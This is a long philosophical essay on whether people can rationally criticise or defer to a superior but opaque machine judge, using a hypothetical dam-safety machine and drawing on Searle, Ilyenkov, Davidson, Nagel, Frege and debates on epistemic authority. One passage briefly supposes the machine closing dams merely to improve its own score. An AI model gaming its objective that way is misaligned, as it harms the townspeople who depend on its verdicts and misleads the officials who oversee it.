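Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. They had to learn the concepts from examples, because nobody had described them in words.

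The sample was only four people, and since all of them saw the solutions, practice alone may explain part of the improvement. The researchers had also already discarded the concepts that they could not teach to another network, so the experiment cannot show that humans could learn those. Still, humans could learn the thinking behind some of AlphaZero's strangest moves, so the strangeness of a move does not prove that the thinking behind it is closed to humans.

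### Symbols that mean nothing to the machine

The American philosopher John Searle described the best-known example of the third claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man does not understand a word of the exchange. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

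Suppose the questions are about dams, and 95% of the answers are right. The man doesn't know the subject is dams, but the people outside understand every answer and can disagree with it. So reasoning may mean nothing to whatever carries it out and still be intelligible to everyone else. Opacity is nearly the reverse, since a process can be opaque to humans no matter how much it means to the machine.

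The usual objection to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection answer that his head might then contain a second understanding that he can't access. Both this idea and memorising a rulebook of that size sound strange, and it is hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuitions about the case.

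In a newer version of the claim, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argued in 2025 that language models complete patterns of words and do not form beliefs or models of the world. The part about models of the world can be tested, and there is some evidence against it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. Whether the network therefore has beliefs about the board depends largely on what one takes a belief to be.

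### Ilyenkov's empty box

The Soviet Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) made a different complaint about thinking machines in "The Mystery of the Black Box", a science-fiction story mocking the Soviet fashion for cybernetics in the 1960s. The story appeared in his book *On Idols and Ideals* (1968). *Ilyenkov Texts*, published by International Friends of Ilyenkov, includes extracts from the book in English.

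An engineer named Adam Adamich believes that human brains are not essentially different from computers, and sets out to build a machine that thinks better than people do. It grows into a society of machines that improve themselves without human help. According to Filosofia's encyclopedia entry *Ilyenkov, Evald*, the machines include a brain on spider legs, a lazy flying saucer and a set of hands with no brain.

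In *The philosophical disability of reason*, Chukhrov describes a machine, a thinking ear, that has learned to hear everything on the planet. There is no sound in space, so it has no need to hear any better, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines set up a supreme device, called the Black Box, that makes contradictions like this vanish. They worship it, and Filosofia adds that none of them can remember when or how it came into being. The Black Box stays silent if it receives two inconsistent inputs, and at the end it turns out to be empty.

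In Chukhrov's account the machines also accuse Adam Adamich of thinking too much, cut off his head and fit a memory device in its place. Спиваков (2021), in *Мыслящая плесень, распластанная на камнях далеких планет* ("Thinking mould spread over the stones of distant planets"), focuses more on the machines' fate. They hold a general meeting, admire the empty box for withstanding contradiction so well, and decide to become like it, which destroys them. The action takes place in the last millionth of a second before the breakdown, and the laboratory records an overloaded lamp as the cause.

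Ilyenkov thought that thinking starts with contradictions. A calculating device can solve a problem or discard it, but a person who runs into a contradiction may have to restate the problem in different terms. Suppose the gauge at a reservoir shows less water seeping through the dam, while the stream below the dam is rising. The Black Box would delete one of the readings. The contradiction would lead an engineer to ask how both could be true, and she might discover that water was escaping by a new route that bypassed the gauge.

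In a 1966 essay with Alexander Arseniev and Vasily Davydov, Ilyenkov argued that thinking keeps rebuilding its own rules and does not happen inside a brain. In his view, a brain cut off from human society thinks no more than a telegraph pole does. People think with tools, language and institutions that others have made, and they learn to do so by living with other people.

He later found support for this at a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where teachers began by guiding a child's hand and spoon to the mouth and gradually worked up to teaching language. Several pupils went on to Moscow University. When somebody asked one of them, Alexander Suvorov, how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, he replied that he and his friends saw and heard "by the eyes of all our friends, all people, all humankind".

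According to Спиваков, the 1966 essay gives two ways in which a machine might think, and rejects both. The first is to build an entire civilisation of machines, as in the story. The second is to give a machine every organ through which a person takes in human culture, including the sexual organs. The essay treats the second as pointless because people can already produce thinking bodies.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani agrees that thinking has a history and isn't tied to any particular organ, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that thinking has therefore been artificial all along, and that there is no reason it should not move to another material. He holds that one can break it down into functions and carry them out on a computer. Spivakov regards Ilyenkov's own theory as a subtler version of this view, in which one of the functions is continually rebuilding one's rules.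 On this reading, the two philosophers would disagree only about whether a machine could perform that function.

A defender of machine thought could add that Ilyenkov made his case easier by choosing a device that erases contradictions. Someone could write a program that treats conflicting gauge readings as a reason to look for a leak. Modern language models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them some contact with the shared culture that Ilyenkov thought a mind needed, though they do not live in it as the children at Zagorsk did. The story shows that removing contradictions is not the same as thinking, but it does not show that machines could only ever remove them.

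The story is more persuasive about purpose. The ear's target is to hear better, but further improvement would do nobody any good, and the ear has no way to judge whether it should stop. Reasoning is purposeless in this sense when it pursues a target that nobody has any reason to care about, even if it does so extremely well. Chukhrov uses the story against Luciana Parisi, a theorist who values computation partly because it need not serve any final purpose. Human organisations can do the same thing, as when an office keeps refining a monthly report that no one reads.

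### Which kinds of meaninglessness block criticism

Opacity prevents the engineer from finding a fault by reading through the machine's steps, but she can still look for one by experiment. She could give the machine the same dam twice, changing only its name. If the verdict changed, she would have a good reason to distrust it, even without following the machine's steps. The researchers who beat KataGo found its weakness in a similar way. A defender of step 4 would have to show that the machine has no faults that such experiments could reveal, and opacity alone does not establish that.

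People can criticise a machine's verdicts even if its reasoning has no content for the machine. A barometer has no beliefs about the weather, but people can say that it is reading too low and give their reasons. Because the barometer cannot be persuaded, they address their criticism to whoever made it or relies on it.

This claim undermines the argument it was meant to support. Much of the six steps' persuasiveness comes from imagining a mind with deep reasons that humans are too limited to grasp. If Searle is right, the machine has no such mind, and there are no thoughts behind its verdict for humans to miss. The reservoir machine would then be an excellent instrument. That might be a very good reason to rely on it, but checking it would not be irrational.

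A lack of purpose makes criticism easier. Someone with ordinary hearing can object that the thinking ear has no reason to keep improving. If the reservoir machine were closing dams merely to improve its own score, the townspeople could object without knowing anything about concrete. But their objection would not bear on whether its verdicts about safety were correct.

The remaining possibility, that humans lack the machine's concepts, is the most serious obstacle. Its effect depends largely on whether the unfamiliar concepts appear only in the reasoning or also in the verdict. If the machine reasons in terms no human understands but concludes that the dam will fail within ten years, people know what it has predicted. They can look for evidence against the prediction and see whether the dam fails. If the verdict is also in terms no human understands, people cannot tell whether it is true,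 so they have no way to criticise it. But the inspectors cannot mark it either, so such verdicts could never contribute to a record showing the machine to be superior, and nobody would have grounds for step 1.

A defender of the argument could reply that the machine might build its track record on questions humans understand before moving on to questions they do not. People would then have some reason to think it was right without knowing what it was right about. To rule out criticism permanently, the defender must also claim that humans could never acquire the missing concepts, even from examples as the grandmasters did. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a mind so completely untranslatable.

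## Whether an intelligence could be wholly beyond human interpretation

If Davidson was right, we would lose our reason for believing that a machine judges better than any human if nothing about it, including its verdicts, could be put into human terms. Yet the argument against human criticism looks most threatening when it claims both that the machine has this superior judgement and that it is wholly beyond human interpretation.

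### Davidson on understanding a stranger

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) attacked the view that people may have systems of concepts so different that nobody could translate one into another. He pointed out that supporters of this view tend to explain the foreign concepts in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi, a Native American language, contains a metaphysics alien to English speakers, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

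Davidson's main argument starts from what someone would have to do to understand a complete stranger, with no dictionary. It goes roughly like this:

1. To credit a stranger with a belief as definite as "this dam will fail within ten years", an interpreter must understand some of the stranger's sentences.
2. At first, the interpreter can find out only which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and in what circumstances.
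3. Whether the stranger accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what the stranger believes, and the interpreter knows neither.
4. The only way to begin is to assume that the stranger is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and to choose meanings that make this so.
5. So any stranger whom the interpreter manages to understand will turn out to agree with the interpreter about most things.
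6. So nobody could be in a position to judge that a stranger's beliefs or concepts were radically different from their own.

The *principle of charity* is the assumption that the stranger is mostly right. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the smaller mast's position, but if they have good eyes and a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

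Charity allows disagreement. An engineer can conclude that a colleague is wrong about one dam, but only because they agree about what dams, water and cracks are. Without that agreement, she could not tell whether her colleague had made a mistake about the dam or was talking about something else.

Interpreting the reservoir machine also requires charity. Suppose it prints only a circle or a square for each dam, and nobody knows what the symbols mean. The inspectors compare the symbols with the condition of the 1,000 dams they have opened up. The machine was right about 950 dams if a circle means "safe" and a square means "unsafe", but only 50 if the meanings are reversed. The inspectors will naturally take a circle to mean "safe", but the machine had no score until they chose a reading. If the symbols had no connection with the condition of the dams, or with anything else people could identify,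 nobody would have any reason to call the machine a good judge.

This applies only to the machine's verdicts. Its reasoning might still be beyond the inspectors.

### A language that nobody could translate

Davidson has a separate argument against completely untranslatable languages. He considers a short version of it, that any evidence that people could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity was not language. He thinks this is true but needs an argument, so he asks what else could make an untranslatable activity a language.

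One answer is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and a language that organises the world must similarly pick out things in it. If it picks out the same things as English, people can translate at least part of it.

Another answer is that the sentences of a language fit the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that anyone understands this combination. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth must produce, for each sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that people cannot understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true without the idea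 of translating it.

This is more doubtful than the argument from charity. If a friend who reads Hungarian says that the first sentence of a Hungarian letter is true, people who know no Hungarian can understand and believe the friend's claim. Davidson could reply that the friend, at least, can translate the sentence. But the friend might be a machine that could not pass the translation on to them.

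Davidson discusses a case in which people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how people would know that the Saturnians were translating. A Saturnian might seem to say so, but people would then have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian correctly.

He seems to conclude this too quickly. If people had talked successfully with Saturnians about everything else for years, they would have some reason to believe what the Saturnians said about Plutonian. Similarly, a machine that the engineers understood could tell them that a cleverer machine was reasoning about something they would never follow. That would be evidence of a mind that humans could not interpret, but it would depend entirely on trusting the machine that the engineers understood.

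### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson's view was a form of idealism, because it seemed to limit what exists to what human beings can think about. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes Nagel's target as the thesis that whatever exists must be "possibly conceivable by us".

The word "possibly" allows for learning. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but they can learn to. Grandmasters similarly learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero's games. Nagel claims that there may be things humans could never conceive of unless their minds improved dramatically.

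Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never understand many truths, however patiently others teach them. Other beings could be as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people. Nagel then supposes that one of these people takes up philosophy and suggests that there may be truths that nobody like him could grasp. He would be right, and it is hard to believe that he would be talking nonsense.

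Edward objects that Nagel has only explained why his own view is the natural one, and does not discuss Davidson's Tarski-based argument for departing from it. The objection is fair, but Davidson's use of Tarski is not convincing enough to outweigh Nagel's example.

The example of the nine-year-old and the adult gives less support to the idea that a machine could be wholly beyond interpretation. The child can know that the adult understands more because they agree about ordinary things such as shoes and rain. When the adult predicts an eclipse on Tuesday, the child understands the prediction and sees it come true. Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, as long as it generally succeeds elsewhere. If a superior machine is to adults as adults are to nine-year-olds, people can understand many of its claims but not others.

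A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books uses a more extreme comparison, suggesting that humans may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog cannot understand calculus. But a dog also cannot have grounds for believing that humans are right about calculus. If humans were in the dog's position, the machine might be superior, but they could have no reason to think so, and so could not be irrational for failing to defer to it.

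### Sentences that people can read but not follow

Edward also describes a way for Davidson to accept much of what Nagel wanted. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they go through the variations on the board using only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move". The child still cannot follow, and tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases.

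A child can have every concept that an explanation uses and still not understand it, so a truth can be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond their understanding. Davidson denied that there could be truths that only some other language could express, but his view allows for superior beings whose sentences people could translate into English but could not understand.

The reservoir machine could be like this. Engineers might translate all its reasoning into English, define every term, and end up with ten million pages. The reasoning would still be opaque, but its concepts would all be familiar, and any engineer could check a particular page for mistakes.

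### Above reason and against reason

A machine whose reasoning people cannot follow differs from one that contradicts what they know. Locke drew the same distinction between things above reason, such as the resurrection, and things contrary to reason, such as the existence of more than one God.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed the distinction in his *Theodicy* (1710). He held that a truth is above reason when the human mind, or perhaps any created mind, cannot comprehend it. A claim is against reason only if it conflicts with something absolutely certain, such as a truth of logic, and not merely with what people are used to.

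Pierre Bayle had said that there are rational objections to Christian mysteries that no one can answer by reason, and that believers should hold on to the mysteries anyway. Leibniz replied that a really unanswerable objection proves that the doctrine is false. He thought believers could accept a mystery without understanding or proving it, as long as they could answer objections to it.

The same rule would be reasonable for a machine. If it predicts a dam will fail and offers a proof nobody can follow, the verdict is above reason. People may accept it because of the machine's record, or wait until they have tested it in some other way. If the machine reports that a reservoir now holds exactly three million cubic metres of water and also exactly four million, the verdict is against reason. An engineer can reject it even though the machine generally judges reservoirs better.

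People make mistakes about which claims are against reason. Before Einstein, most physicists would have said that two lightning strikes either happen at the same time or do not. According to relativity, they can be simultaneous for someone on a station platform and not for someone on a passing train. This sounds contradictory until one adds that simultaneity depends on the observer's motion. The engineer should therefore ask whether the machine means two different things by "holds", just as Davidson's listener considers what the friend means by "yawl". If the machine can remove the contradiction by explaining its words, it has answered her objection with a reason.

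### Frege's new kind of madness

Someone might reply that human logic could be a limitation, and that a greater mind might follow a different logic. Descartes held a similar view about God. He thought God had freely created the truths of logic and could have made contradictory statements true together, although human minds cannot conceive how.

The German logician Gottlob Frege considered a version without God in his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). Some of his contemporaries held that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work, a view called *psychologism*. Frege argued that if they met beings whose laws of thought contradicted human ones, they would have to say that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for humans. He would instead call the beings' way of thinking a "hitherto unknown kind of madness".

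According to the law of identity, every object is identical with itself. Frege pointed out that on the psychologistic view the law would have to mean something like "people in the year 1893 cannot accept that an object differs from itself". That is a claim about people, so it could be true of humans and false of aliens. The original law does not mention people or dates, so anyone who accepts it must think that a being who denies it is wrong.

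James Conant's *Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991) finds a deeper problem in Frege's discussion of logical aliens. Two judgements conflict when they cannot both be true, so anyone who says that the aliens' judgements conflict with human ones is already applying ordinary logic to both. But if the aliens' utterances are merely different from human ones, with no logical relation between them, there is no disagreement. Conant compares this to the moos of two cows, which can differ but cannot contradict each other.

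If this is right, nobody can coherently say that a machine's alien logic has refuted human beliefs. The machine's "unsafe" overrules the engineer's "safe" only if the two judgements are incompatible, and in that case she and the machine share enough logic for her to argue with it.

Not everyone reads Frege as saying that illogical thought is impossible. According to *Logic, judgment, and inference*, a paper on the same passage, Frege allowed for it partly because he held that logic prescribes how people ought to think, which they can fail to do. It would also be absurd to say that anyone who makes a logical blunder has stopped thinking.

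One compromise is that a thinker might contradict itself quite often, as long as it treats a contradiction as a fault once someone points it out. Similarly, a chess player who accidentally moves a knight to the wrong square is still playing chess, and will usually take the move back when told, but a player who sees no reason to take it back is no longer playing. People could test a machine by showing it an apparent contradiction in its reasoning. If it corrected itself, or explained why there was no contradiction, it would be open to at least one kind of criticism.

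The philosopher Graham Priest has argued that a few contradictions are true, such as the one that follows from "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. But Priest's opponents understand his arguments and try to refute them, so he is unlike Frege's aliens. A machine might also persuade people to change their logic through arguments they can understand.

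If the machine's only output is that the dam is both safe and unsafe, in the same sense of "safe", the officials cannot use the verdict, because it gives them no more reason to close the reservoir than to keep it open.

### Negarestani against Land and Roden

Frege and Davidson wrote about beings that make judgements and speak. Some philosophers think that future minds might do neither. Reza Negarestani disagrees with them in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) and argues for a "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible". In a sympathetic review, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, Moynihan (2019) describes the issue as whether intelligence is the power to be correct or mere power. If it is the power to be correct, there must be standards of correctness, and others can ask whether the intelligence meets them.

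*Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) summarises Negarestani's main argument, a long thought experiment about a robot named Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned to use symbols. At first Kanzi has only sensors and a few built-in preferences. It can detect a fuzzy grey shape moving towards a black one, but has no concept of either. Two other robots, which can already speak, teach it to connect sounds with what it senses.

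This is not enough for Kanzi to mean anything by the sounds. To understand the word "red", it must know that whatever is red is also coloured and is not green. It must also respond when the other robots contradict it or report things it cannot see. Negarestani thinks this is how Kanzi learns to distinguish how things seem to it from how they are. He concludes that a mind capable of judging truth and falsity needs a shared language and a community that can correct it. A machine with such a mind could also revise its goals in discussion with others, so he sees no need to fear that it would be malevolent.

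He adds that people who predict an incomprehensible superintelligence usually describe it as pursuing goals, assessing its values and improving itself. Humans use all these concepts to understand one another, so someone who relies on them cannot also say that the superintelligence is beyond every human concept.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who influenced Negarestani's early work, expects machine intelligence to leave human reasoning behind. Le, who takes his side, presents Land's example of Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank. Many computers keep copies of a single record of payments and compete to solve mathematical puzzles for the right to add to it. The record settles without discussion whether someone has tried to spend the same coin twice. Land takes this to show that a system can separate the real from the fake without giving reasons, and can do it better than people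 who argue. He writes that "there cannot be an intellectually compelling reason" to believe criticism of Bitcoin from a human philosophical standpoint.

Bitcoin's history provides a counterexample. In August 2010 someone exploited a programming error to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the system is supposed to produce at most 21 million. Developers released a corrected program within hours, users installed it, and the network abandoned the version of the record that contained the extra coins. The developers and users had a reason to think the record was wrong, and they acted on it.

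Bitcoin is also an unusually easy case because, under its rules, the record determines who controls a coin. If every computer in the network agrees that a payment took place, then for Bitcoin's purposes it did. But a dam can be unsafe even if every machine has recorded it as safe.

Land also argues that complex behaviour can come from many simple units linked together, without any explicit rules. This is true, but it is also roughly true of the human brain. It means that intelligence need not be built out of explicit reasoning, not that the finished system could never give reasons or respond to them.

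David Roden, another British philosopher, makes a more careful argument in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*. He describes what he calls *hyperplastic* agents. Such an agent can make changes as small as it likes to any part of itself without ceasing to be an agent or losing this ability. Roden then uses one of Davidson's own theories to argue that people could not interpret such an agent.

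Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. A hyperplastic agent considering whether to alter a million of its internal connections could work out the physical effects, but without laws linking these to beliefs, it could not deduce what it would believe afterwards. Roden concludes that talk of beliefs and desires would not help the agent predict the results of its own alterations, and humans who tried to understand it in those terms would do no better.

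The weak point in Roden's argument is the move from "no strict laws" to "useless". No strict law connects coffee with wanting to go on working, but people who drink coffee late at night can predict its effects fairly well. A hyperplastic agent might find similar rough patterns in itself. Even if it could not predict what it would believe after an alteration, others could still interpret it between alterations if these were not too frequent. The argument is strongest for an agent that alters itself faster than anyone can learn its habits.

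Neither side has fully proved its case. Negarestani needs to show that every possible intelligence depends on a shared language, but Kanzi's education shows at most how one kind of mind could develop. Even if every intelligence did depend on a shared language, the machine might exchange reasons only with other machines, in ways that humans cannot follow, just as adults can reason with one another in ways that nine-year-olds cannot follow.

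Land and Roden need to show that a system is intelligent, and that it is the better judge, without using the kind of interpretation they say is impossible. Bitcoin does not meet this condition, since people know what it is for and can tell when it has gone wrong. Roden describes hyperplastic agents as a possibility, and he would have to say what observations would distinguish one from a complicated object changing for no reason.

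### A machine that only gets results

Suppose a water authority connects a machine directly to its reservoir valves. The machine prints no judgements and answers no questions. Over thirty years, none of the authority's dams fails and no town runs short of water, which no human operators have ever achieved.

On Negarestani's account, this machine lacks a mind in the full sense because it cannot exchange reasons with anyone. Davidson's method of interpretation could not begin either, because there are no sentences for the machine to accept or reject. Land could reply that the machine plainly does the job better than people who deliberate about it. Roden could draw on his work on music. *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* argues that improvisation involves a kind of autonomy that rules do not constitute. On this view, the machine might respond skilfully to each new storm without following any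 rule it could state.

The two sides can agree about whether to rely on the machine even if they disagree about whether to call it intelligent. People used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. Good evidence that the machine gives correct answers could likewise justify relying on it, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

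The machine's success counts against some objections. If an engineer says that opening a valve will flood the town, and the machine opens it and the town stays dry, she was wrong. If this happens often enough, she should become much less confident about objections of that kind, even if she can't interpret the machine's reasoning.

Suppose officials let a machine they cannot interpret control a town's reservoir valves, and a woman warns that the town will flood. Strictly speaking, the machine has not contradicted her, because it never said that the town would stay dry. She is disagreeing with the officials, who can argue with her in the ordinary way. To call the machine superior, they would have to treat what it does as an answer to some question. For example, if it almost always lowers a reservoir two days before a flood, they could read this as a forecast. They would then have begun to interpret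 the machine, using a standard they already had for floods.

Now suppose the machine opens and closes the valves for thirty years in a pattern that nobody can connect with floods, droughts or anything else people care about. It might be succeeding at a task no human could understand, but a machine with a loose wire might behave the same way. If nobody could tell the two apart, the officials would have no reason to trust this machine more than the broken one.

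## Whether a more reliable source should replace one's own judgement

Officials who can read a machine's verdicts and know its record have a reason to trust it, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Suppose an engineer disagrees with the machine only because she thinks the dam is sound. She can't point to a faulty gauge or test the verdict. According to step 3 of the argument, she can't rationally criticise the verdict, because she has neither found a fault in the reasoning nor obtained a judgement as reliable as the machine's. According to step 6, she can't rationally accept it either.

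Philosophers have discussed similar cases, mostly involving human experts, in terms of *epistemic authority*. An epistemic authority is a source that other people have reason to defer to because it is better placed to judge a subject. The main dispute is about what those people should then do with the reasons they already had.

### Raz's argument from track records

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed his theory of authority for law and politics. He held that an instruction from a genuine authority replaces a person's own reasons for acting, rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He still knows that he is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but he doesn't weigh these considerations in deciding to stop.

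Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the same idea about belief. If an authority believes something, that is a reason to believe it which replaces one's other reasons on the matter (*preemption*). Someone may treat a source this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the source than by trying to work out the answer herself.

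If Zagzebski is right, step 6 is false, since an engineer who believes the machine because of its record is relying on her own reasoning about which sources to trust.

Raz's main argument for preemption is that someone who defers only partly to a more reliable authority makes more mistakes than someone who follows it every time. Lackey (2018) quotes the argument at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Raz imagines that he first makes up his own mind, then gives some extra weight to the authority's answer. When this changes his mind, he makes mistakes only as often as the authority, but otherwise he makes them as often as he did before, which is more often than the authority does.

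Suppose an improved reservoir machine is right about 99% of dams, a good engineer is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 dams, they will disagree about 2,060. The machine will be right in about 1,980 of these disagreements and the engineer in about 80, or 3.9% of them.

Now suppose the engineer follows the machine except when she feels especially sure, which happens in a quarter of their disagreements. If she is no more likely to be right when she feels sure, she will be right in 20 of these 515 cases and wrong in 495. She will score 9,425 out of 10,000, when she could have scored 9,900 by deferring every time.

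This result hardly depends on the assumption of independence. When two judges give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference between their scores comes from the questions on which they disagree. The machine's score is 1,900 higher than the engineer's, so it must be right in 1,900 more of their disagreements than she is. Even if she were right about all 100 dams that the machine gets wrong, she would be right in only 100 of 2,100 disagreements, or 4.8%.

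So step 3 is correct about a critic who has only her own opinion. Unless she is at least as reliable as the machine, she should expect to be wrong when they disagree.

The engineer could also believe neither answer. Zagzebski reports that Arnon Keren, who otherwise supports preemption, raised this objection to Raz's argument. Someone deciding whether to sell shares must either sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgement and so at least avoid a mistake. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so people should believe when it believes and suspend when it suspends. She allows that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth should suspend judgement more often. When the engineer and the machine disagree, the machine is right about 25 times for each time she is right. She should therefore suspend judgement only if she thinks a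 false belief is at least 25 times as bad as a true one is good.

### Replacing reasons or outweighing them

Lackey points out that people could follow an authority every time without discarding their own reasons. They might weigh those reasons and find that the authority's verdict always outweighs them. This is the *total evidence view*, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with all the others.

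On the figures above, the two views lead to the same answer about every dam, but with different levels of confidence. The machine is right 99.7% of the time when the engineer agrees with it and 96.1% of the time when she disagrees. Someone who ignored her opinion would be 99% confident in both cases and could not tell which verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

Lackey also argues that following an authority every time is worse than following it except when one knows that it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. The first exception would help, because nobody can know something that is false. But people often think they know things they don't, and an engineer who made an exception whenever she felt certain might end up like the one who scored 9,425. Whether an exception helps depends on how well she can pick out the authority's mistakes.

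Lackey also objects that preemption seems to stop people from rejecting absurd verdicts. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, a churchgoer has a great deal of evidence that he is wrong, but preemption seems to forbid her to use it. Zagzebski had discussed a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thought that the patient could stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his own belief about the pills more than his judgement of the doctor. Lackey replies that this patient is just weighing the evidence, which preemption was meant to rule out.

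Thomas Grundmann, a German philosopher who has defended preemption with Jan Constantin, thinks Lackey is right about this reply but wrong about preemption. *Preemptive Authority* compares an expert's word to a particular kind of counter-evidence. Suppose Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. However vividly red they look, their appearance is no longer a reason to think they are red, even though the colleague hasn't said they are another colour, and looking again won't help.

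According to Grundmann, an expert's verdict has a similar effect on a layperson's reasons. The expert has normally considered all the layperson's evidence and weighed it more skilfully. If the layperson adds her own reasons to the verdict, she will either count the same evidence twice or weigh it badly. Her answer will then move away from the expert's, and she has grounds to think any such move is a mistake.

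This argument works only under three conditions, which Grundmann sets out. The layperson must have no reason to think that

- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks,
- the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or
- more than one answer would be a rational response to the evidence.

Because of the first condition, preemption leaves the engineer free to use her knowledge that a gauge is faulty if the machine lacks that information. But if her only reason is that the gauges show little seepage, and the machine has already taken the same readings into account, she should set that reason aside.

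An expert's verdict also doesn't override reasons from outside the expert's field. A patient told to take 4,000 pills can reject the advice because he would have heard if doctors prescribed that many, and not having heard is evidence about what other doctors think. A reader who knows no physics can still object when a physicist contradicts herself. And someone who feels terrible pain needn't believe a doctor whose scan shows none, since the doctor can't feel it.

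Grundmann denies that sounding absurd is by itself a reason to reject a verdict. Suppose a rope is pulled tight around the Earth's equator, and somebody makes it 12 metres longer and lifts it evenly off the ground. Most people guess that the gap would be almost nothing, but it would be about 1.9 metres. A circle's radius is its circumference divided by 2π, so adding 12 metres to the circumference always adds 12 ÷ 2π metres, or about 1.9 metres, to the radius. A machine much more intelligent than people would presumably give many correct answers that sound absurd to them.

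Grundmann accepts that his view sometimes leads people badly astray. He says it would be rational for the churchgoer to believe her pastor if she lives in an isolated community and has never heard of any moral expert who disagrees with him, and that rational beliefs can be false. They can, but Lackey's complaint is that the community's teaching has also shaped her judgement of whom to trust. In a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that experts who prey on those who trust them pose a further problem, including for the newer versions of preemption. Someone who trusts such an expert may have little besides her own sense that something is wrong, and she needs to be able to use it.

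Lackey also asks what a person should do when two authorities disagree. If each verdict replaces all her other reasons, she can't weigh one against the other. Constantin and Grundmann would have her suspend judgement. This seems right if the authorities are equally reliable, but it wastes good evidence if one is more reliable than the other. If one machine is right 99% of the time and another 95%, and they make their mistakes independently, the better one will be right in 84% of their disagreements.

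Other objections concern people who already have good reasons for a correct belief. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger criticises Zagzebski's "Hobbesian approach" to authority. An engineer may have excellent reasons to believe that a dam is unsafe, and then learn that the machine has reached the same conclusion. It would be odd if she had to replace her reasons, which explain what is wrong with the dam, with the bare fact that the machine reached that conclusion. Katherine Dormandy similarly objects that preemption cuts people off from good grounds for their beliefs. She would let them rely on both the authority's word and their own reasons.

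Grundmann replies that the layperson is safer relying on the expert even when they agree, since she may have reached the right answer by luck. He thinks she can still aim for understanding, but she should first believe the expert and then practise reasoning about the subject on the side. Once her practice answers regularly match the expert's, she has become an expert herself and can rely on her own reasoning.

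This is a sensible way to learn from a teacher, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the engineer's reasons are at all independent of the machine's, their agreement raises the chance that the verdict is right, from 99% to 99.7% in the example. Grundmann could reply that the expert has usually considered the engineer's reasons already, so their agreement adds nothing. That is a factual question about each source, which records of past cases could help to settle.

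In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower form of preemption, which allows people to rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, answers the ten most common objections and argues that laypeople can take experts' authority seriously while still scrutinising it.

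### Whether a machine can be an authority

Zagzebski already allowed that objects could be authorities. A satellite navigation system may count as one because its owner will get home more reliably by following its directions. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* notes that the book even counts a strategy as a possible authority. But she agreed with a critic that authority in the fullest sense also involves trust between people, which a navigation system can't provide.

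The German philosopher Rico Hauswald has made the fullest case for *artificial epistemic authorities*. Lange groups him with philosophers who define an authority by what it does for people, such as helping them gain reliable knowledge. By this kind of definition, a machine without beliefs or intentions could qualify. Other philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to explain its reasons, which would rule out the reservoir machine.

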